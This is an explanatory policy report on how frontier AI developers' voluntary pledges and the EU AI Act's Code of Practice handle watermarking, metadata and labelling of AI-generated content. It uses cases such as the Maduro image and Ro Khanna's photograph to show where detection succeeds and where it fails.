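# Voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers and the marking of AI-generated content

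## Background: company commitments and the ways to mark AI-generated content

Provenance marking means attaching to content, or embedding in it, a machine-readable sign that an AI system made or altered it. This mark may be a record stored in the file or a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or choice of words. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Since 2023 they have promised governments and one another that people will be able to tell when content came from AI. Many of these promises are voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that no law requires a company to make. A European Union law now requires much of what the companies had offered.

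US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and within days an image was circulating that showed him in custody near an aeroplane, flanked by people in military fatigues. Anyone who received it might reasonably wonder whether AI had made it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran several copies through Google's reverse image search. The search returned the notice "made with Google AI" for some copies. This notice appears when Google's software finds SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI products embed in what they generate or alter. Other copies of what looked like the same picture produced no notice. Full Fact suspected that people had cropped, filtered or photographed those copies, destroying the watermark.

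This case raises four separate questions: whether the maker of the AI system applied a mark, whether the mark survived, whether a particular person can read it, and what a positive result proves. Google had applied a mark, and it survived in some copies. Nobody can see a SynthID watermark, so the recipient had to know that Google offers a check and think of using it. A positive result proved only that a Google product had generated or altered the picture, since Google has said that the watermark cannot distinguish a new image from an edited one. The answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, left the same point open. Euronews (2026) quoted it as finding that most or all of the image "was generated or edited with Google AI". To show that the scene was false, Full Fact also had to compare it with real footage, in which the people around Maduro wore black jackets.

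A company can keep a promise to mark every image it generates and still leave recipients unable to tell that an image is AI-generated, because a promise to apply marks does not guarantee that the marks will survive or that anyone will be able to read them.

### From company policy to law

Commitments differ mainly in who can hold the company to them. The weakest is a company's own policy, which it can adopt, narrow or drop without anyone else's agreement. For example, OpenAI reports in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that it began attaching provenance records to DALL-E 3 images in 2024.

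In a joint industry pledge, companies publicly make the same promise together, as a group of technology firms did in Munich in February 2024 over deceptive AI content in elections. A firm that breaks the pledge loses some standing with its peers. Joining a standards body is similar, but helping to write a standard does not commit a company to using it in every product. OpenAI joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2024, alongside camera makers, media organisations and software companies.

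Seven companies made a pledge to the US government at the White House in July 2023. A government is a more powerful audience than the public alone, and officials can later ask difficult questions about such a pledge, but breaking it carries no penalty in itself.

A code of practice is tied much more closely to the law. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drew up for the European Commission, is voluntary to sign. Once a company has signed, every measure introduced with "will" is mandatory under the Code, while those introduced with "encouraged" or "may" are optional. Public authorities monitor compliance. Signing does not conclusively prove that a company obeys the law, but it makes enforcement more predictable. In its guide to the Code, the European Commission promises that enforcement will focus on whether signatories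 adhere to it. A company that declines to sign has the same legal duty and must show in some other way that it complies.

The strongest form is law, in this case Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026).

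One practice can help a company meet several of these commitments at once. OpenAI's image marks began as company policy and now help it comply with the Code and the Act. But OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's prose only for users in the EU, and gives the AI Act as the reason. This is one product from one company, but it suggests that the law prompted a step that voluntary commitments had not.

### Providers and deployers

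EU law divides the duty to mark AI-generated content between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, for example, and Google is the provider of Gemini. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a newspaper or an advertising agency. Providers must add machine-readable marks. Deployers must add visible or audible notices to deepfakes (realistic fakes of people, places or events) and to AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI privately do not count as deployers, so the provider's mark may be the only sign that a picture they made for fun and posted is AI-generated.

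A company is both a provider and a deployer when it builds a system and publishes what the system makes, for instance when the developer of an image generator uses it for its own advertisements. The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organisations that had signed the Code by 18 November. Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers', so 56 signed both, including Lufthansa, Lenovo and Getty Images. DLA Piper warns that when several suppliers stand between the model and the public, each may assume that another is handling the marking.

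### Four techniques

Companies have four main ways of telling people, or software, where content came from.

| Technique | What it can convey | What destroys it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: a notice that a person can see or hear | That AI made or altered the content | Cropping, retouching, reposting without the caption | Anyone who notices it |
| Signed metadata: a cryptographically signed record attached to the file | Which tool made or changed the file, when, and who signed the record | Screenshots, file conversion, platforms that strip metadata | Anyone with software for the standard, if it is an open one |
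| Watermark: an imperceptible signal in the content itself | Usually little more than that a certain company's system processed it | Heavy cropping or compression; for text, paraphrase or translation; deliberate attack | Whoever holds the key, and people whom the key-holder lets use a detector |
| Fingerprinting or logging: a record that the company keeps of its system's output | That a copy matches something the system produced | Deletion of the record, or changes too great for a match | The company, and anyone it allows to search |

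Signed metadata carries the most detail. The company signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and other people's software can then verify who signed it and whether anyone has altered the signed content since. The leading format is C2PA's open standard, whose records are called Content Credentials. Camera manufacturers and news organisations use it too, so a Content Credential does not by itself show that AI was involved, and one has to read the record to find out. The weakness of signed metadata is that the record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot does not capture it.

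A watermark travels inside the content, and pays for that by carrying very little. The software makes many changes, each too slight for a person to notice, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey from the US standards agency, treats this as a communication channel of limited capacity. The designer can spend the available changes on a longer message or on repeating a short one so that it survives editing. Making more changes, or larger ones, gets round the limit but starts to spoil the content. For text, most of the methods that NIST surveyed convey only the fact that the watermark is there. (NIST also counts visible logos as "overt" watermarks. The EU Code and OpenAI keep the word for signals that people cannot perceive.)

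Most watermarks also depend on a secret key, which the detector needs. If the company published the key, a forger could use it to put the company's watermark on a genuine photograph, so the public mostly checks for watermarks through the provider's own detector. OpenAI runs a public page that checks images, audio files and PDFs, but only for its own signals. In October 2026, Google opened a public platform that also covers tools from industry partners, according to Kohli (2026) in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, counted four companies in all. These detectors find no watermark in content from any other generator, or from an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) if the person running it has left out the watermarking step.

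Fingerprinting and logging add no mark to the content, so there is nothing to remove. A log is a verbatim record, usually of text. A fingerprint condenses an image or a recording into a short description that still matches after moderate changes. Both require the company to keep records of what its users generated, which raises privacy concerns. NIST noted in 2024 that nobody had yet studied the approach extensively. Under the EU Code, both are optional and cannot satisfy the law alone.

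Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to use both metadata and watermarks on most content, because the two fail under different conditions. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata.

### Marks and classifiers

A watermark detector looks for a pattern that one provider deliberately added to its models' output. People often confuse these detectors with AI-text classifiers, such as Pangram, which guess from style or statistics whether a machine wrote a passage. A classifier needs no mark or cooperation from the provider, so it can be tried on text from any model.

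Unmarked text should match a watermark's secret pattern only by chance, which gives the provider a principled way to estimate the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked content that its detector wrongly reports as marked. A classifier offers no such basis for an estimate, because its errors depend on how closely a person's ordinary writing resembles a model's, which varies from writer to writer. Similar tools exist for images and sound, and the Code groups all such methods under "forensic detection". In June 2026, Bontcheva and colleagues judged these methods too immature to meet the Act's quality requirements.

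### Origin and truth

Marks carry information about how content was made, not whether it is accurate, and a recent case shows how easily the two are confused. On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, posted a photograph of a football game that he was watching on television with his father. OpenAI's checking tool detected a SynthID watermark in it, according to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026). Khanna replied that he had used AI to blur some family photos for privacy, and posted a version with those photos blocked out instead, in which the tool found no watermark. The explanation depends partly on Khanna's word, but the second picture supports it.

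Lead Stories initially read the watermark as a sign that OpenAI's tools had "created" the image. But according to OpenAI, a detected signal indicates only that one of its tools processed the file, and does not show whether, or how much, the tool generated or edited it. A day after the Khanna article, Lead Stories published *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026), about an entirely invented scene that somebody had made with OpenAI's tools. A result of "detected" alone would not distinguish that image from the one of the congressman's living room.

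Detectors can also be wrong about whether content came from AI. Full Fact (2026) found in October that Google's tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool.

Content made without AI can also mislead. In the same week as the false Maduro picture, Full Fact checked a 2024 video that people were sharing as footage of the US strikes on Venezuela. A perfect record of the video's origin would have exposed the wrong date, but only to someone who looked it up, and the lack of an AI mark might have made the false caption more believable. NIST calls this risk a "false sense of trust". The labels that the EU Code asks deployers to use are explicitly meant to inform people about artificial origin, not to serve as a guide to trustworthiness.

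### Timeline

Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025) and Digital Watch's *EU updates voluntary code for labelling AI-generated content* (2026) give the dates of the Code's two drafts. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives the date of the final text.

| Date | Event |
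|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 16 February 2024 | Technology companies sign an accord on deceptive AI election content in Munich |
| 21 May 2024 | AI companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| September 2025 | Work on the EU Code begins |
| 17 December 2025 | First draft of the Code |
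| 5 March 2026 | Second draft of the Code |
| 10 June 2026 | Final Code |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's marking and labelling duties begin to apply |
| 7 October 2026 | Google opens its checking platform to the public |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty extends to systems already on the market before 2 August |

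## What the commitments promise about disclosing generated content

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the White House pledge in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists their eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The fifth commitment, under trust, covers marking. The companies promised mechanisms to let users tell whether "audio or visual content is AI-generated, including robust provenance, watermarking, or both".

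The commitment covers only "audio or visual" content, which leaves out the text a chatbot writes. The words "or both" let each company choose its technique. Provenance here seems to mean a record of origin, such as signed metadata, so a company could rely on metadata alone, and a screenshot would then remove every mark. The word "robust" should rule that out, but the companies did not define it or set a test for it.

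The explanatory paragraph under the commitment limits it to publicly available systems that a company introduced after its watermarking system was ready. The companies set no deadline for having one ready, so there was no particular day on which a company would have broken the promise. An image generator released before the watermark was ready could stay unmarked indefinitely, and the longer a company took to develop its watermark, the more of its products were exempt. The drafters probably only wanted to spare companies from refitting old products.

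The companies also promised software or an API (an interface that other programs can call) to determine whether content came from their system. They did not say who could use these tools. The commitment is about what users can understand, so it most naturally means that users should have access. But a company that limited its detector to staff and a few journalists could still say it had built the promised tool. The mark had to identify the service or model, but not the user.

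Two kinds of content are exempt. One is anything "readily distinguishable from reality", which would include most cartoons. The other is content designed so that people will recognise it as coming from the company's AI, such as the default voice of an assistant.

In July 2023 the companies also limited the commitment to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The commitment therefore excluded every image generator the public was then using. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, read the commitments as applying only to the next generation of models. If "current" means July 2023, as the examples suggest, the limit now matters little for images, because a new generator that could not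 beat DALL-E 2 would find few users. The companies named no benchmark model for sound or video, so it was never clear which voice-cloning tools would count.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has the same fifth commitment but a different scope. Each company's promise covers only models more powerful than its own best model at the time. For Stability, which develops the Stable Diffusion image generators, this includes its next flagship even if a rival's is better, but excludes less powerful models even if their images are realistic.

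The government's summaries were broader than the commitments. When the White House announced the September group, it described a promise to ensure that users know when "content" is AI-generated, without limiting this to sound and pictures. The preamble to the July text refers to content "altered or generated by AI", but the numbered commitment covers only content that AI generated or created. Anyone who relied on these summaries would have expected marks on chatbot text and on photographs retouched with AI.

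Nobody had the job of checking that the companies complied. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, pointed this out within days in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and called for enforceable rules. Davis Wright Tremaine saw one indirect route to enforcement through the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which can act against deceptive business practices and has found in the past that breaking a public promise may be one. Such a case would be hard to bring over a promise with no date and no standard of robustness.

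### The other codes and pledges

Two later texts reuse the White House wording. One is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, guidance from governments that organisations can choose to endorse. AGORA (2023), an archive of AI policy documents, dates it to 30 October 2023. The seventh of its 11 actions repeats, almost word for word, the White House sentence about identifying the service or model but not the user.

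The G7 governments dropped the restriction to audio and visual content, so the action covers text as well, and added the qualification "where technically feasible". Organisations should "endeavor to develop" tools for checking content, which is weaker than the White House promise to develop them, although the G7 specified that the tools are for users. The tenth action encourages work on shared technical standards, including for watermarking. The governments also undertook to develop ways of monitoring the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that they gave this task to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which was piloting a reporting framework by October 2024.

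The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 also borrow from the White House pledge. The Seoul signatories were a more international group, including Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Elon Musk's xAI also signed, though it had never publicly signed the White House pledge, as FedScoop noted in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

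In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm a list of "current best practices" that follows the eight White House commitments in order. The entry on marking omits the White House text's reference to robust provenance and watermarking, as well as the explanatory paragraph that promised tools for checking content. The companies undertake only to develop and deploy "mechanisms" for recognising AI-generated sound and pictures. Since the Seoul commitments concern only highly capable general-purpose models, a company could argue that they do not cover a stand-alone image generator.

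Canada's voluntary code of September 2023 asks developers of publicly available systems for a "reliable and freely available method to detect content generated by the system" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). The code mentions watermarking only as an example, so a good enough classifier might also qualify. Of the six texts, only this one makes detection the main promise and requires it to be free. The commitment covers all kinds of content, with a "near-term focus" on audio-visual material.

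Some developers of the systems that the code should cover have not signed it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Bard and Llama as good examples of such systems. The department's list of signatories has 46 names, including Cohere, IBM, BlackBerry and Mastercard, but not OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft. The department intended the code as a bridge to a law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. An early version, *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023), describes the measures as applying "in advance of binding regulation". The current version no longer contains that phrase. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*.

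The oldest of the six texts, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, comes from outside government. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, media organisations, academics and campaigners, published it in February 2023. The text distinguishes direct disclosure, such as labels, from indirect disclosure, which covers embedded marks. Under these practices, toolmakers should make "best efforts" to embed indirect disclosure when they train models and build software. Creators should disclose that their content is synthetic, especially where not knowing would change how others perceive it. Publishers and platforms should disclose synthetic content that they confidently detect.

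These practices apply to realistic sound and pictures that someone has "generated or modified", commonly with AI. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that what counts as realistic depends on the audience's media literacy, a difficulty that the White House exemption for unrealistic content does not address. The Partnership on AI's *Industry leaders launch framework for responsible use of AI generated media* lists OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok and the BBC among the launch partners. Supporters promise to contribute a case study each year, but the organisation does not audit or certify them.

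The Munich accord has the narrowest purpose. In *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the companies set out to counter convincing fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about how to vote. Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* names 20 signatories, and the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* later put the number at 27. TikTok, Snap and X signed as well as the AI developers, so the accord included both companies that could mark content and companies that could read the marks and show users a label.

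Its promise on marking is "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate", to realistic audio, video and images that users generate. The promise covers realistic content in general, not just election content, presumably because developers cannot know which images will be used in a campaign. Platforms promised to try to detect deceptive election content, and one suggested method was to read marks that AI companies had applied using open standards. Models intended for research or mainly for business customers are exempt. The signatories also conceded that no combination of metadata, watermarks and classifiers could fully deal with the problem.

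| Text | Kinds of content | Action promised | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, February 2023 | Realistic sound and pictures, generated or modified | Best efforts to embed disclosure; creators and publishers disclose too | None | Steps towards marks that the wider community can find, with open-source technology |
| White House, July and September 2023 | Realistic sound and pictures | Provenance records, watermarks or both, for new models in scope | None | Tools or APIs for each company's own content; access unspecified |
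| Canada, September 2023 | Any, with audio-visual content first | A reliable way to detect the system's output | None | The detection method itself, free of charge |
| G7, October 2023 | Any | Authentication and provenance mechanisms, where technically feasible | None | Companies "endeavor" to give users tools |
| Munich accord, February 2024 | Realistic audio, video and images | Work toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate | None; the steps run "through 2024" | Platforms seek to detect deceptive election content |
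| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sound and pictures | Mechanisms that let users recognise AI-generated content | None for marking | None specified |

None of the six texts sets a deadline for companies to mark generated content. The only date in the fourth column is the year the Munich commitments expire.

### Three hard cases

Most of the commitments do not cover text written by chatbots. The White House and Seoul commitments and the Munich accord cover only audio and visual content. A chatbot could therefore tell voters the wrong polling day in writing without producing "Deceptive AI Election Content" as the Munich signatories defined it. The Partnership on AI excluded text from its practices because text has different benefits and risks, but suggested that the practices might still be useful for text.

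The remaining two commitments, Canada's and the G7's, each contain a qualification that companies can use to avoid them. A Canadian signatory can say that it is still in the "near term", though this becomes less convincing every year. The G7 code lets a company that endorses it argue that marking text is not technically feasible. That argument became harder to defend once OpenAI began watermarking ChatGPT's prose in the EU.

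Anthropic counts the G7 code among its commitments and reports on it publicly, in an account last updated on 23 July 2026. In a two-sentence entry on marking, the company says that Claude produces text and a spoken version of text, that it has worked with industry and academia to explore watermarking, and that it is preparing to comply with "applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines". Anthropic thus responded to a voluntary code that covered Claude's main product by referring to the law. The White House commitment hardly applied to that product, since it excludes text and the default voices of assistants.

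The Partnership on AI's definition clearly includes a photograph taken by a person and retouched with AI, because it covers modified media and specifically mentions inserting artificial elements into authentic pictures or removing real ones. The preamble of the White House text includes altered content, but the numbered commitment does not. That commitment ends with a plan to help people distinguish content "generated by users" from content generated by AI, but a retouched photograph fits both categories.

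The Munich accord has the same split. Its definition of deceptive content includes altering a candidate's appearance or voice, and platforms committed to work on making clear when realistic content was "AI-generated or manipulated". But the step on attaching marks mentions only AI-generated content. The G7, Canadian and Seoul texts also refer only to generated content, or to content created with AI.

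A company could argue that its editing tool generates a new file, so every edited picture counts as AI-generated. OpenAI's practice is consistent with that view, since Ro Khanna's partly blurred photograph carried a watermark. But the White House commitment did not clearly require one, so another company could leave such edits unmarked without breaking the commitment.

Anyone who generates an image with an open-weight model can leave out the watermarking step. The Munich accord is the most explicit about such models, since its scope includes "open foundational models", but its signatories promised only to work towards marking. The Partnership on AI counts open-source developers among its toolmakers and recommends building traceable elements into training data and outputs. This recommendation comes closest to addressing the problem, because a mark that the model has learned to produce is harder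 to omit than a separate step in the software. The organisation admits that adding durable disclosure remains an open research problem.

The White House text applies to "publicly available systems", which surely include downloadable models. The companies did not settle whether a developer keeps its promise if it publishes a model with a watermarking step that users can delete. Canada's wording is stricter in principle, since it commits developers to providing the public with a reliable way to detect what their systems make, with no exception for modified copies. A developer that published its model's weights probably could not do that today. Under the G7 code, it could argue that this is technically infeasible. None of these promises binds a hobbyist who modifies the model or a start-up that builds an app on it, unless they have signed too.

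### Marking among the other promises

In the White House pledge, companies promised to mark generated content and also to test models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and use AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Despite its gaps, the marking commitment is one of the more concrete of the eight. It specifies a product feature and a checking tool, whereas the promise on societal research includes a commitment "generally" to empower trust and safety teams.

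Safety testing gets much more attention than marking. The White House text lists the dangers that testers should look for, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The companies also promised to publish the results of safety evaluations and adversarial testing with each significant new model, but they did not promise to publish how much of their output carried a mark or how well the marks survived.

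The gap had widened by the Seoul summit. The commitments made there, as copied in AGORA, are mostly about severe risks. Companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also agreed to publish a framework for doing this by the next summit, in France, and to be publicly transparent about how they were carrying out the numbered commitments. Marking AI-generated content appears in a list of best practices before the numbered paragraphs, so neither the deadline nor the promise of transparency applies to it.

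Three of those frameworks show how far the two subjects have separated. The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July) cover recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. According to Anthropic's summary, the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as AI development.

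OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Persuasion is the risk closest to deceptive content, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* placed it outside the framework. The company handles persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

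Google DeepMind (2025) likewise organises its Frontier Safety Framework around levels of dangerous capability, and in April 2026 it added a lower tier to catch less extreme risks sooner.

None of the three companies built its severe-risk framework around marking as a risk or threshold, even if a framework mentions it in passing. A company can therefore comply fully with its framework without marking any content. The frameworks start from the worst a model could do and require stronger safeguards as it becomes more dangerous. Marking fits poorly into this system of thresholds because it applies to all generated content, including holiday pictures and advertisements, however harmless the model.

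### The US pledges since January 2025

The change of administration did not cancel the White House commitments, because the companies had made the promises themselves. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments were separate from that order and predated it. However, the companies no longer had a government that wanted to hear about their progress. The National Archives now keeps the texts on a frozen copy of the Biden White House website.

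The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but they did not specify whose regulations. The surrounding text is about American laws and executive action, so the natural reading is that US rules would have to replace the commitments. A company that wanted to drop the fifth commitment might argue that the EU's marking duties have now replaced it, at least for its European users.

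Between the November 2024 election and the inauguration, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with government or about responsible AI. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article contains no reply from the other seven, including Google, Meta and Apple. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of these areas, with or without the pledge.

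Around the start of March 2025, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its transparency website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the deletions included pledges to share information about risks and to research bias, while commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery remained. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied publicly that this was not "a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

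In its July 2026 account, Anthropic links each area of its work to the commitments that the work helps to fulfil. These include the G7 code, the Seoul commitments, the Munich accord and a White House pledge on sexual abuse imagery, but not the separate 2023 White House commitments. Anthropic links its short entry on marking to the G7 code and a business pledge from Seoul. The omission of the 2023 commitments does not mean that Anthropic has withdrawn from them, and Clark said that the company still follows the White House promise on marking.

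## The EU Code of Practice: a voluntary code backed by a legal duty

The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is voluntary, as were the commitments companies made at the White House in 2023. The difference is that providers that don't sign the Code must still mark what their systems generate, as Article 50 of the AI Act has required since 2 August 2026. The Code, which Bontcheva and colleagues completed on 10 June, sets out one way to do this.

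The Commission's AI Office, which helps to enforce the Act, appointed six independent experts to draft the Code. According to the Commission's guide to the Code, the process included three rounds of consultation and more than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and national governments. Companies could argue for gentler wording, but they did not decide the final text.

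### What Article 50 requires

Under the Act, providers must ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This duty covers text as well as sound and pictures, and altered content as well as new content, which settles two of the hard cases that the earlier pledges left open. The Act exempts tools that merely assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. The exemption presumably covers software that corrects the colours in a photograph but not software that adds a person to it, and a lot of retouching falls somewhere between the two.

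The marking must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as this is technically feasible, taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The G7 code has a similar escape clause. Under the AI Act, however, a regulator can reject the company's view of what is feasible.

The Commission published guidelines on the scope of these duties on 20 July. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidelines exclude from the marking duty translations, source code, short outputs, messages between machines, and intermediate versions in a closed production process if the final version carries a mark. The exclusion for source code is large because AI now writes so much of it. Business systems can also be exempt, but only if the company does not intend the output to leave the organisation, runs the system in a controlled environment and has safeguards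 against foreseeable misuse. Systems open to consumers or the general public never qualify for this exemption.

Under the guidelines, an open-source AI system has to comply like any other, but a component that is not a complete system, such as a model on its own, falls outside Article 50. A developer that publishes only the weights of an image model therefore has no marking duty under this article. The duty falls on a company that builds an app from those weights and offers it in the EU under its own name. Regulators can pursue the company behind a commercial app, but the rule does little about a person who downloads the weights and runs them at home without a watermark.

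The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every official language, although the duties were to begin 13 days later. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, now describes them as adopted and offers the translations. The delay probably mattered little in practice because, as McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* points out, the guidelines are non-binding.

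### The transition and the fines

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to give providers of existing systems four extra months. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the marking duty began. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, while anything launched later had to mark its output from its first day. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had all been on sale for years, so the extra time was available for some of the most widely used products.

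Deployers had no such extension, so between August and December a broadcaster could have had to label a deepfake made with a tool whose provider did not yet have to mark its output. Neither duty applies retroactively to content that was already public. According to Reed Smith, the relevant date for a deepfake is the day it was generated, and for text it is the day of publication. An article that a chatbot wrote in July and a website published in September therefore needs a label, unless an editor has taken responsibility for it.

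For most companies the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could in theory be fined €3 billion. For small and medium-sized firms the maximum is whichever figure is lower. National regulators enforce these rules, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The AI Office enforces them for the systems it supervises, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces them for the EU's own institutions.

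### What signatories must do to mark content

The provider section of the Code consists of four commitments: to mark content, make the marks detectable, meet the Act's quality requirements, and test and document all of this. The text below uses "must" where the Code uses its binding "will".

For images, audio, video and text in a file format such as PDF, Word or HTML, signatories must use both signed metadata and a watermark. The metadata only has to record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and include a digital signature and, if the time is available to the system, a timestamp. The Code does not name a standard for these records and refers only to "relevant established standards or best practices". IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, interprets the Code's references to provenance standards as meaning C2PA and related work.

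A reply in a chat window needs only the watermark, but the same words in a PDF need metadata too. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) is exempt because current methods cannot watermark it with even basic reliability. This exempts many social media posts and product reviews. Text just above the threshold must be watermarked, even though the drafters accept that the watermark may be less reliable than in a very long text.

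Signatories may one day be able to drop one of the two layers. The Code allows them to use a different technique, possibly a single one, if they can prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well as the two layers. A single layer is already enough for some physical products that generate mainly instructional content in a closed environment, as long as the output cannot leave the product.

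Signatories must also make their best efforts to preserve existing metadata. If a user uploads a photograph with a Content Credential and asks an AI tool to change the sky, the tool should keep the record of where the photograph came from, as far as this is technically feasible. The company's terms of use must forbid people from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata, except for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough. This clause does not mention watermarks, but a separate rule bars signatories from selling or promoting tools whose purpose is to defeat either kind of mark.

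Online platforms that strip metadata are a weak point, because the Code only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve it. Meta, Google and Microsoft all signed as providers of AI systems, and all run such services. A company could therefore attach metadata to an image in its generator and delete it on its social network without breaking its commitments under the Code, leaving only the watermark to identify the image as AI-generated.

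### Detection, quality and testing

The White House signatories promised tools for checking content but did not specify who could use them. Under the Code, signatories must open their detection tools to the public wherever the public may encounter the content. They can do this by publishing a specification, releasing software or running an online service. Checking must be free, except that a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if its running costs are substantial. Even then, it may not charge regulators, the police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society organisations.

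For watermarks in free-form text, however, a company may limit detector access to verified experts in those professions and institutions while the detectors remain unreliable enough to mislead people. The restriction is sensible because a false result could get a student accused of cheating, but it also leaves ordinary readers with no right to check the only mark a chatbot's reply carries. Bontcheva and colleagues intend the restriction to be temporary but set no end date.

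The detection tool must also tell the user whether it found metadata, a watermark or something else, as far as technically feasible. It must delete uploaded content immediately after the check. Users must be able to download a signed copy of the result, which could help a newspaper defend a decision to reject a picture. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can read the old marks. If it shuts down its detector without replacing it, it must give the tool to the authorities, so regulators could still check old content even though the public no longer could.

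The Code sets no minimum scores for its quality requirements. It explicitly gives no quantitative measure of effectiveness, which depends on whether people can use the detector and understand its result. For reliability, signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied content, including content their systems did not make, but the Code does not define "low". For robustness, they must consider many ordinary changes, including compression, screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, paraphrasing and repeated translation. They must also assess deliberate attacks, such as copying a watermark onto someone else's picture.

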